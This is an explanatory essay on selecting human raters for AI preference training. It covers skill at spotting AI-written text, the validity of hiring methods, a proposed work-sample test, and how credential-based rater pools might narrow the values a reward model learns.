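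The study can't show whether exposure to AI text matters more than profession, because the frequent users also did work such as editing, copywriting and creative writing. The researchers chose four of them because they resembled the first. Their success is good evidence that people who write or edit with AI can recognise its prose, but it doesn't show how well a journalist who avoids chatbots would do, or an accountant who uses them every day. The gap between frequent and infrequent users was so large that a study with ten people in each of four groups, combining frequent and rare use with writing and non-writing jobs, could probably settle this.

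Exposure seems the more natural explanation, at least for knowing a model's favourite words, but it doesn't guarantee success with a new model. One of the five, who had relied too much on signs of informality, identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had the model disguise its style. Another, who hadn't used Anthropic's Claude before, did worse with it. But three others who were also new to Claude identified at least 97% of its articles, so some of what they had learned carried over.

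Skill at spotting AI text is almost useless in an ordinary comparison of chatbot answers, because a model wrote both. It could help if the guidelines ask for less formulaic prose, since someone who notices stock phrases can mark them down. It would be most useful to the reviewers who catch OpenAI's contractors using chatbots to do their rating, though software may do that job more cheaply. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well as the majority vote in Russell and colleagues' study, but it missed nearly all of the fine-tuned passages in the study of literary prose. A developer that wants human reviewers can test candidates directly without asking about their careers. A 60-article test would cost $120 per candidate at the $2 an article that Russell and colleagues paid.

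## What predicts rating skill better than a degree?

A developer that asks candidates to sort human articles from AI ones is giving them what hiring researchers call a work sample, a test in which people do part of the job. These researchers have compared work samples with interviews, degrees and experience for about a century. They studied ordinary jobs rather than AI rating, so their figures are only a rough guide here, but they have tested the value of degrees far more often than anyone in AI has.

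### How well hiring methods predict performance

The standard measure of a hiring method is its validity, which DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe as the correlation between people's scores and their later performance on the job. A validity of 0 means that the scores are useless, and 1 means that they predict performance perfectly. "Performance" usually means a supervisor's rating. Supervisors often disagree, which makes every method look worse than it is, so researchers apply a correction:

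`validity = observed correlation / sqrt(reliability of the performance ratings)`

For tests of job-specific knowledge, the observed correlation is 0.31. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the validity is 0.31 / √0.60, or 0.40.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods, and their figures for validity, or how well a method predicts job performance, were long the standard. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) concluded that many of these figures were too high. Validity also varies between workplaces, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a value that validity should exceed in about 90% of them.

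| Method | Average validity | 90% of workplaces exceed | Gain from hiring the top 20%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Level of education | 0.10 | unknown | 0.14 |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

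The 0.10 for education is the 1998 figure, which Sackett and colleagues left unchanged because the original source gave too little information to re-evaluate it. Newer research mostly supports it. *Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a blog about hiring tests, describes Ng and Feldman's review of nearly 300 studies, which found a correlation of 0.09 between education and supervisors' ratings. Education's correlation with performance in training programmes was −0.03, so there was no sign that better-educated employees learned new procedures more easily.

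Education correlated more strongly with ratings of creativity (0.25) and objective measures of performance (0.24). A rater's accuracy on gold items is an objective measure, so 0.10 may underestimate how well education predicts rating skill. Ng and Feldman didn't analyse types of degree, so their review can't show whether a law degree helps someone rate legal answers.

Job-knowledge tests are better predictors when they test knowledge specific to the job. Across 164 studies, the average observed correlation was 0.22, but it was 0.31 in the 59 studies that used job-specific tests. If every study counts equally, the other 105 averaged about 0.17. A test of legal knowledge should therefore work much better for choosing raters of legal answers than for choosing general raters. A licence to practise law or medicine is partly a job-knowledge test, because getting one requires passing exams, and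 it may well predict specialist rating skill better than level of education does.

The figure for structured interviews is harder to apply to AI video interviews like Mercor's. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough evidence on newer methods of this kind.

### What a higher validity is worth

On a bell curve, the top 20% of people average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If a recruiter hires the top 20% on some measure, their average job performance should be above that of all applicants by:

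`gain = 1.4 × validity`

This gives an average gain in accuracy of 0.46 standard deviations from hiring by work sample and 0.14 from hiring by education. If raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, those gains are 3.7 and 1.1 points. The multiplier depends on how selective the recruiter can be, and falls to 0.8 if the recruiter hires half of the applicants.

Recruiters can also combine methods. If two methods have validities a and b, and their scores correlate at c, the best weighted combination has a validity of:

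`combined validity = sqrt((a² + b² - 2abc) / (1 - c²))`

Schmidt and Hunter put the combined validity of a work sample and a test of general mental ability at 0.63. With the revised validities of 0.33 for the work sample and 0.31 for the mental ability test, and a correlation of 0.38 between the two, the combined validity works out to 0.39.

Education adds little by the same formula once a recruiter has a work sample. If education correlates at 0.2 with work-sample scores, using both raises the validity from 0.330 to 0.332. Even if they were uncorrelated, the validity would rise only to 0.345. A recruiter who can test candidates on the work itself therefore has little reason to consider their level of education as well, unless it predicts rating much better than it predicts other work.

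### Pools that contain only graduates

A company that hires only graduates may find that education doesn't predict who rates well. This is weak evidence that education is unimportant, because everyone in the company has a similar amount of it. Researchers call this problem range restriction. If r is the correlation among everyone who might apply, and u is the spread of education in the company divided by the spread among those people, then:

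`correlation in the company = u × r / sqrt(1 - r² + u² × r²)`

Suppose the correlation between education and rating skill is 0.30 among all possible applicants, and the company's graduates vary half as much in education as those applicants. The company would then observe a correlation of only about 0.16. If all of its raters had the same level of education, it couldn't calculate a correlation.

Researchers have long known about this restriction in the range of scores, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they overcorrected for it. Earlier reviews took their correction from studies of job applicants, where the restriction can be large, and applied it to studies of existing employees, which make up about 80% of the total. Few of those employees had been hired using the test being studied, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Mostly for this reason, the estimated validity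 of mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Some researchers still favour larger corrections, but Sackett and colleagues calculate that correcting for even an extreme case of this indirect restriction would raise their estimates by at most 0.04.

Education could be an exception because employers often select people by it directly. If employers hired only the better-educated half of applicants, the spread of education among their staff would be about 60% of the spread among applicants. An observed correlation of 0.10 would then correspond to 0.17 among all applicants. That estimate is probably too high, since the blog post describes the 0.10 as already corrected. Even 0.17 is only about half the validity of a work sample.

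### Political forecasters

Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting gives another reason to prefer results to credentials. He asked political experts to estimate the probabilities of future events, then compared their estimates with what happened. Professional standing was a poor guide to accuracy, and the way people thought was a better one. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds tended to beat those who explained everything with one big theory. In his later Good Judgment Project, past accuracy also predicted future accuracy, and a short course improved people's forecasts.

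Tetlock could measure this because forecasts can be scored:

`penalty = (probability given - outcome)²`

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lucky guess makes little difference to the average over hundreds of questions.

Parts of a rater's work can be scored in a similar way. A developer can check whether a computer program passes its tests, or whether the statute cited in the tenant's answer exists. For judgements like these, the developer can keep a record of each rater's accuracy and ignore their CV. But there is no way to check whether one apology letter is warmer than another. A good record on checkable items is probably some evidence of skill at these judgements too, because careful reading helps with both, but it isn't evidence of good taste.

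Developers can turn some questions of taste into forecasts by asking raters which of two answers most users would prefer, then polling users to check. This favors raters who understand the public, whatever their profession. It would be a bad way to choose raters for answers the public often misjudges, such as confident legal advice.

### Time, instructions and pay

A good rater can still give bad ratings in bad conditions, such as a short time limit. If two answers are 400 words each and a rater reads 240 words a minute, reading both once takes three minutes and 20 seconds. A rater with only two minutes has to skim, and legal knowledge won't help them judge the sentences they skip.

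Clear instructions matter too, as Nakamura and colleagues' PhD students found when they rewrote their definitions. Feedback also seems likely to help, because raters who never learn which gold items they got wrong may keep making the same mistakes.

How a developer pays raters also matters. If raters earn $1 per comparison, someone who takes four minutes over each one makes $15 an hour, and someone who takes one minute makes $60. Raising the rate to $2 makes the job more attractive, but the careless rater still earns four times as much. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush, though the developer then needs another way to discourage people from working slowly.

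Journalists have collected many accounts of working conditions. A freelance reporter told Nieman Lab that most of her projects for the platform Outlier paid $17 to $20 an hour and that she mostly worked in 30-minute blocks. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) also reports complaints about unexplained dismissals. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, describes a system that cut people's pay for overtime. These accounts give good reason to worry about rating quality, but they don't measure it. Published experiments that vary time limits, pay or feedback for raters of AI answers seem to be rare.

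### The rater's state during a session

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could change what raters prefer. They hypothesize that raters who work under sustained strain, or who read many distressing conversations, come to favour answers that immediately and unconditionally validate the user's feelings over answers that move on to advice.

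If raters produce a fraction f of the comparisons under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then:

`observed preference = normal preference + f × δ`

With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, raters prefer the comforting answer 53% of the time when the figure should be 50%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the extra three points. In the Bradley–Terry model, that difference puts the comforting answer's score about 0.12 above the other's. Optimising the language model can then enlarge the effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

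When many raters are under the same strain, the problem is also harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgements within each group correlate at only 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk tested no raters or models. They propose an audit that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings. The audit could show whether their measures work, but they accept that it couldn't show whether raters' stress caused any difference. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu's training, so any stress among human raters may have affected Tulu only indirectly.

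The direction of the effect is also speculative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters to seek comfort, partly based on attachment theory, but tired raters might just as easily prefer the shorter answer. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether strain changes raters' preferences by giving them the same comparisons early and late in a session, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time, and checking whether their choices shift in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose comparing raters who have clinical training in regulating emotions with raters who don't. If the trained group's preferences changed less under strain, that would be a good reason to hire therapists to rate conversations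 about abuse or suicide.

### Contractors who had a chatbot do the rating

A credential describes the person a developer hired, but another person or an AI may be doing the work. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their rating. One contractor said that people are "let go for it all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work.

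Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which says it forbids its experts to use language models and immediately removes anyone it catches. Some of the judgements the dismissed people submitted came from a chatbot, whatever their qualifications. If a lawyer pastes two answers into ChatGPT and copies its verdict, the developer pays a lawyer's rate but gets ChatGPT's assessment of the legal writing instead of the lawyer's.

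*Fortune's A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were already using AI to label data. Low pay may have led some of them to do this, but the dismissals at Mercor suggest that hiring people as experts doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI's reviewers have to catch such people by judgement alone. A guide that Cox obtained forbids them to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to consider the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue. Signs include repetitive words, certain habits of punctuation and very fast work. These can help with written critiques, but a rater who only picks the better answer leaves no writing to check.

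False accusations are a risk if few people cheat. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the critiques, and reviewers are as good as the frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study, who caught 93% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones. Then AI wrote about 62% of the critiques they flag. If the reviewers are only as good as the study's other participants, AI wrote about 5% of the critiques they flag. A developer should therefore test its reviewers too, and look for more evidence before dismissing anyone.

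Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Gold items would expose both habits quickly, since a rater who chooses at random gets about half of them right and one who picks the worst answer gets far fewer. They are much less likely to expose someone who copies a good chatbot's answers, because those answers may be correct.

### A hiring test for raters

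Rating is unusually easy to turn into a work sample, because the job consists of short tasks that a candidate can do at home. A developer could combine the measures of rating skill in a test like this:

1. **Screening.** Give every applicant 20 easy comparisons and reject anyone who gets fewer than 16 right. Someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of passing.
2. **Gold items.** Give those who pass 50 comparisons from the kind of work the project involves, with the real guidelines, time limits and search tools. Specialists should have settled the answers independently. In about half of the pairs, the worse answer should look better, for instance because it is longer or cites an invented source.
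3. **Planted errors.** Show 40 short texts, 20 of them with an error, and ask which ones are wrong and why.
4. **Repeats.** A week later, show 40 of the comparisons again with the two answers swapped.
5. **Writing criteria.** If the job involves rubrics, have candidates write two. Apply them to a fresh set of answers and see whether the scores match the specialists' ranking.
6. **Recheck.** After three months, mix new gold items into the ordinary work of the people who got the job.

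Candidates should share their screens for some of the items in the second step. If someone does much worse on those items than on the rest, they may have used a chatbot when nobody was watching, though being watched also makes some people nervous.

A high score is better evidence of skill on a longer test. Suppose applicants' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. On a 50-item test, luck adds a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so differences in skill account for two-thirds of the variance in scores. Someone who scores 90% is probably about 87% accurate. Scores would correlate at 0.82 with true accuracy on similar items. Hiring the top 20% of scorers would raise average accuracy by about 9 points. The real gain would be smaller, because people may try harder on a test than they do months into the job, and no test matches the job exactly.

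The planted errors give a less precise result. A candidate who finds 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 4 of the 20 clean texts has a sensitivity of 1.7, with a 95% margin of about 0.9 either way. That is precise enough to reject people who can't find errors, but not to rank the good candidates.

If a comparison takes three minutes and a short text takes a minute and a half, steps 2 to 4 take five and a half hours. At $50 an hour, this costs $275 per candidate, or $1,375 per hire if one in five candidates is hired. A rater who works 20 hours a week for three months at that rate costs $13,000, so the test adds about a tenth to that cost.

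Developers should let people without degrees take the test, and record everyone's credentials but hide them from the markers. For specialist work such as housing law, they can replace some general items with items from the field, so that a self-taught expert can pass and a lawyer who doesn't know the field can fail. They should also check who the cut-off excludes. Sackett and colleagues report that, in other jobs, the average gap between White and Black people's scores is 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, 0.54 on job-knowledge tests and 0.23 in structured interviews.

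If a rater who did well on the hiring test does badly at the recheck three months later, the likely causes are fatigue, boredom, a change in the guidelines or use of a chatbot to do the work, and the developer can look into those before replacing the rater. The developer can also check how well its hiring test predicts later accuracy by correlating hiring scores with recheck results. With 200 raters, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.12.

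Range restriction affects this calculation too. If the developer hires only the top 20%, a test with a true validity of 0.33 will appear to have a validity of about 0.16, and the developer might wrongly abandon it. To avoid this, the developer could also hire a few dozen randomly chosen people with lower scores and keep their ratings out of the training data. If these hires included people with and without degrees, the developer could check whether a degree predicts later accuracy among people with the same test score.

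## Does hiring by credential narrow the values in preference data?

A hiring test can find people who read carefully and catch mistakes, but careful people still disagree about values. When two answers differ mainly in their priorities, the reward model learns the priorities of the raters the developer hired. If most of those raters share a profession, the chatbot's answers may reflect that profession's outlook.

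Hiring by credential narrows the values in preference data only if people with the credential have different values from the public, those values affect their ratings, and the difference remains after training.

### How training magnifies a majority

Consider again the user whose frail parent doesn't want to move into a care home. One answer puts the parent's safety first, and the other puts the parent's wishes first. The public is split 50–50 between them, but 80% of the hired raters prefer the safety answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores depends only on how the raters split:

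`score gap = ln(share who prefer safety / share who prefer wishes)`

A sample of the public would produce a gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the hired raters produce a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The developer then trains the chatbot to raise these scores. Idealised RLHF multiplies the odds of the safety answer by exp(gap/λ), as it does for the comforting answers that strained raters might prefer. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often a chatbot that starts at 50–50 would end up giving the safety answer.

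| Raters who prefer safety | Score gap | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, a chatbot trained on the hired raters' choices would almost never put the parent's wishes first, although half of the public would want it to. But hiring is only part of the problem. As the middle row shows, a representative pool with a 55% majority would also produce a one-sided chatbot, because strong optimisation turns a small majority into a large one.

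The narrower pool would also look more reliable. Two members of the public would agree on this comparison 50% of the time, and two of the hired raters 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If chance agreement is 50%, kappa rises from 0 to 0.36. A developer who judged raters by agreement would therefore prefer the hired pool, and might then drop people who often disagree with the majority. Dropping half of those who prefer the wishes answer would raise the majority from 80% to 89% and the score gap from 1.39 to 2.08. Coyne warns about removing outliers or averaging them away on questions where the minority's view ought to count.

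### Preference learning as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the model doesn't receive. A rater's profession is an example, because the model receives the question and the answers but not the identity of the person who chose. When there are only two answers, the one most raters prefer always gets the higher score, but this isn't always true when there are more.

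They proved that the fitted scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, a well-known voting rule:

`Borda score of an answer = average share of raters who prefer it to each other answer`

Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate matches its average observed win rate. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so answers that win more often on average must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters see every pair of answers equally often.

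Suppose the chatbot can also give a third, balanced answer that sets out both sides. Raters in the larger group rank the safety answer first, the balanced answer second and the wishes answer last. Raters in the smaller group rank the balanced answer first, the wishes answer second and the safety answer last. The table gives the Borda scores when the larger group makes up 55% of the pool and when it makes up 80%.

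| Answer | 55–45 pool | 80–20 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Both sides | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Wishes first | 0.225 | 0.10 |

The balanced answer wins in the mixed pool, even though 55% of the raters prefer the safety answer to it. The safety answer wins in the narrower pool, and the switch happens when the larger group reaches two-thirds of the pool. So narrowing the pool can turn a chatbot that explains both sides of a question into one that picks a side.

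This result depends on which answers the raters see. If nobody compared the wishes answer with the others, the safety answer would win in both pools. Developers often collect just one comparison per question and leave the reward model to generalise, so the theorem only approximately describes what they get. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

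The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 points from the information and the other 80% lose 1 point by having to skip it. Including it then benefits users by 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the answer without it scores 1.39 higher. Professionals tend to earn more than average, so a pool of them might well make this mistake.

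Raters can also exploit the rule. In the 55–45 pool, supporters of the safety answer could make it win by insincerely ranking the balanced answer last, which would cut its score from 0.725 to 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and don't report any raters acting on it.

### Do professionals have different values from the public?

The 80–20 split is invented, and there is little evidence that any profession differs this much from the public on such questions. American lawyers and journalists are widely thought to lean left of the public, but even if they do, party politics is relevant to only a small share of what people ask chatbots. The lawyers who sign up for part-time rating work may also differ from lawyers in general.

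A pool of raters drawn from law or philosophy would probably contain plenty of disagreement. In Kahan and colleagues' study, lawyers and judges were about as divided as the public over risks such as global warming. Philosophers split 60–40 on the doctrine of double effect, which would give a score gap of only 0.41. Neither result shows that the profession's average view matches the public's.

The clearest difference is in taste. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted models' prose. Their verdicts convert to score gaps for the AI passages of −0.99 among the writers and 0.28 among the readers. This shows the mechanism in real data, though for literary style and not for ethics.

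Safety specialists and the public also often disagree about what is unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group of 123 Americans judge 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 people for careless work, they compared the majority's verdict with that of Google's in-house trust and safety experts. The two verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did.

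Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers counted votes. About a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", but under majority rule a conversation that 40% of people consider unsafe counts as safe. A rule that flagged anything 30% of people objected to would presumably agree with the experts more often. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been applying company policy while the other raters applied their own standards. Replacing a crowd with specialists can change the labels a great deal, but the specialists don't necessarily hold different values.

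### Do raters' backgrounds change their ratings?

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) provides the best evidence on education. The researchers recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, matched to the American population by sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 responses on four tasks to create the POPQUORN dataset. For three of the tasks, they estimated how ratings or accuracy varied with education, controlling for gender, race and age. The table shows the difference from people whose education ended with high school.

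| Task | People | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments, from 1 to 5 | 262 | −0.015 (not significant) | +0.052 (not significant) |
| Politeness of work emails, from 1 to 5 | 506 | −0.145 | −0.135 |
| Accuracy in reading comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 459 | +0.027 (not significant) | +0.060 |

Of these tasks, rating offensiveness is the closest to a question of values, and education made no clear difference to those ratings. Race and age mattered more. Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25.

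The result for politeness is statistically stronger, but it may only mean that people with degrees score more strictly, and consistent strictness doesn't change which of two items a rater prefers. The effect is also small. Other participants had rewritten some of the emails to be more polite, which raised the average score by 0.8 points, more than five times the effect of a degree.

In the reading comprehension task, Pei and Jurgens had people highlight the part of a passage that answered a question, then scored the overlap with a trusted answer. People with graduate degrees scored slightly better. This is some evidence that education helps with the reading part of a rater's job, though Pei and Jurgens suggest that these people may simply have jobs that involve more reading.

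The margins of error for these results are too narrow, because the statistical model accounts for differences between texts but not for some people being consistently stricter or more accurate. Each person scored about 50 emails. If one person's scores correlate with each other at even 0.1 after the model's adjustments, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the published one. The politeness effect would still hold after that correction, and the reading effect would hold after a similar one.

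Pei and Jurgens left occupation out of their estimates. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which reuses the POPQUORN data, notes that the dataset also records people's occupations. Someone could add occupation to the estimates, although a sample of this size probably contains only a handful of lawyers and perhaps no philosophers.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied people's reactions to chatbots more directly by having 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the replies from 1 to 100. Where people came from affected which models they preferred. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Part of this could be chance, since the researchers also found that rankings from samples of 100 people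 were quite noisy.

The people in PRISM largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a chatbot reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A narrow pool of raters should therefore do less damage on questions where only accuracy matters.

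Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of people from the British and American samples, let each group choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Small groups were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly. In the United States, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 White people made better choices than representative groups for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who weren't White, a harm that average satisfaction alone would not reveal.

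No choice of model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was an American participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it was on offer.

The groups in this experiment were restricted by gender, ethnicity or age, not by education. But PRISM records education, so a researcher could use the same method to see whether groups of graduates choose models that suit non-graduates badly. That would be a cheap and fairly direct test of whether hiring by credential narrows the values in preference data.

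### Crowdworkers are not representative either

If developers stopped asking for credentials, they would probably go back to recruiting on open platforms, which have their own biases. Kirk and colleagues made an unusual effort to recruit widely, but their participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Outside Britain and the United States, most people on Prolific live in Europe or North America, so the researchers had to set up 33 national studies to get a better balance.

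Samples that researchers call representative usually match the population on only a few traits. POPQUORN and PRISM both used samples that Prolific matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by education or occupation. A developer could therefore buy a "representative" sample made up mostly of graduates.

Pei and Jurgens also argue that an earlier dataset of offensive comments may mainly reflect White raters' views. Its scores correlated at 0.66 with the average scores of White participants in their study, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian participants. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unequal numbers of raters could explain all of it. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, so in a sample that mirrors the population, roughly six would come from White people and one from a Black person. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than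 a single rating. With the level of agreement in this study, the correlation for a single rater would be about 0.42 even if Black and White participants had identical views.

Crowdworkers may still be closer to the public in their values than physicians or lawyers are, but nobody seems to have measured this on chatbot answers. A developer who hires from hundreds of occupations may get a wider mix of people than one who recruits on a single platform. The risk of narrowing is greatest when one profession rates all the answers on a topic. If only physicians rate medical answers, for example, the medical data reflects only physicians' values.

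### Do the differences reach the model?

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion into a test of whose views a language model reflects. The test has 493 questions with ordered answers, such as "very important" to "not at all important", and compares a model with 60 groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) applied it to seven publicly available reward models.

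Yang had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages, as though the model were a population of respondents. The measure of how well these matched a group's answers was:

`alignment = 1 - average distance / (number of answers - 1)`

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the group's answers would have to move to match the model's. If a question has four answers and the distance is 0.6 steps, the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. Yang averaged the alignment over all the questions.

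The reward models matched some groups consistently better than others. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, not the highly educated people one would expect if the concern about credentials applied to these models. But the models' rankings of educational groups were much less consistent with one another than their rankings for most other traits. They correlated at only 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups.

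The method may also favour some groups for reasons unrelated to values. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will look like a population with evenly divided opinions, so it will match a divided group better than a united one. This could be why people with more extreme political views, and certain religious groups, were among the worst matched. All seven reward models date from 2023, before the growth in hiring by credential, so the results can't show its effects.

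In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to look at 150 pairs of answers and estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer, but at 0.57 when it had several acceptable answers. Reward models therefore seem less reliable on questions where people's preferences differ more. However, the estimates came from only three people, who may also have misjudged the public.

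A chatbot doesn't necessarily adopt the priorities its reward model has learned. The language models in Buyl and colleagues' study, for example, did not. A chatbot also absorbs views from the text it learned to predict before any rater saw its answers. A biased pool of raters could therefore have less effect than the 80–20 example implies, or an effect in an unexpected direction.

The weakest part of the case against credentials is still the claim that professionals would choose differently from the public on questions of value. Good evidence shows that some traits affect ratings, and there are good theoretical reasons to think that training can amplify the preference most raters share. But no published study seems to have given the same value-laden comparisons to raters hired for their credentials and to a representative sample. Such a study would be easy to run. With 100 people in each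 group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them for a single comparison is about 13 points, so a gap between 50% and 80% would be obvious. A few dozen comparisons on family, health, money and politics would show whether such gaps are common.

### Should expertise outrank representation?

Narrowing can be a benefit on factual questions, where a profession's agreement may reflect knowledge that the public lacks. If 95% of pharmacists and 50% of the public reject a dangerous dose, the developer should want the reward model to learn the pharmacists' view as firmly as possible. Similarly, weighting lawyers' judgements down to match their share of the population would make the reward model more likely to favour answers that cite invented statutes.

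González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that diversity improves accuracy as well as fairness, because people in different positions notice different things and comparing their views exposes what each group takes for granted. They point to primate research, where explanations of social hierarchy concentrated on males until more women entered the field. They also argue that during the pandemic, experts from outside medicine, such as social scientists and retirement home managers, drew attention to problems that an excessive focus on health had hidden.

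These examples support adding people with other kinds of knowledge to a pool of experts, not replacing the experts with a cross-section of the public. The retirement-home managers, for instance, had relevant knowledge. González Barman and colleagues note that raters may prefer a simple answer to a scientific question over an accurate one, which is a reason to include people who can recognize the accurate answer. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether more diverse raters produce a more accurate model.

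The reply does not hold when an answer mixes facts and values, because a rater who chooses between two whole answers judges both at once. For example, a developer that hires geriatricians for their knowledge of falls also gets their attitude to risk in its preference data.

### Splitting the judgement

Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, which deals with this problem. Geriatricians would judge whether the answer gets the risks right, and a representative sample would judge how it weighs them against the parent's wishes. Even "helpfulness" may need splitting, since it covers both correctness and length, among other qualities. Coyne cites some evidence that ratings of separate aspects work better for training than overall ratings.

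Coyne thinks developers may reasonably follow their own preferences on style, because the product is theirs. A developer could ask the public how much weight to give each of the separate ratings.

Asking raters to judge facts and priorities separately works only if they can keep the two judgements apart. A geriatrician who dislikes an answer's priorities may also judge its facts more harshly. The lawyers studied by Kahan and colleagues mostly kept their politics out of their reading of a statute, but their values divided them when they judged certain risks. Judging the risk of a fall may be more like judging those risks than like reading a statute. A developer could test this by planting the same factual error in answers with opposite priorities and checking whether raters catch it equally often.

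### Quotas, weights and juries

A developer can also change the pool or the weight it gives to each person in it. Suppose half of the public leans left and half leans right, but 800 of a developer's 1,000 raters lean left. Giving each left-leaning rater a weight of 0.625 and each right-leaning rater a weight of 2.5 restores the balance. But the result then depends heavily on 200 people, which makes it noisier. A standard formula shows how much information is left:

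`effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights`

Here the effective number of raters is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640, so balancing the pool reduces precision as much as losing 360 raters would. The effective number falls to 190 if only 50 of the 1,000 lean right, and weighting can't balance the pool if none do.

Weighting also assumes that the right-leaning lawyers in the pool think like right-leaning people in general. They may not, because they have similar educations and incomes to the other lawyers. Balancing the pool on one trait can leave it just as narrow on others, and balancing on more traits makes some groups smaller and their weights larger.

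Quotas avoid the loss of precision by recruiting the right mix of raters from the start, but that mix is hard to achieve. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. After they removed careless raters, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Generation Z and only 27 to Generation X or older. A developer who also needs every rater to be a lawyer would have far fewer people to choose from.

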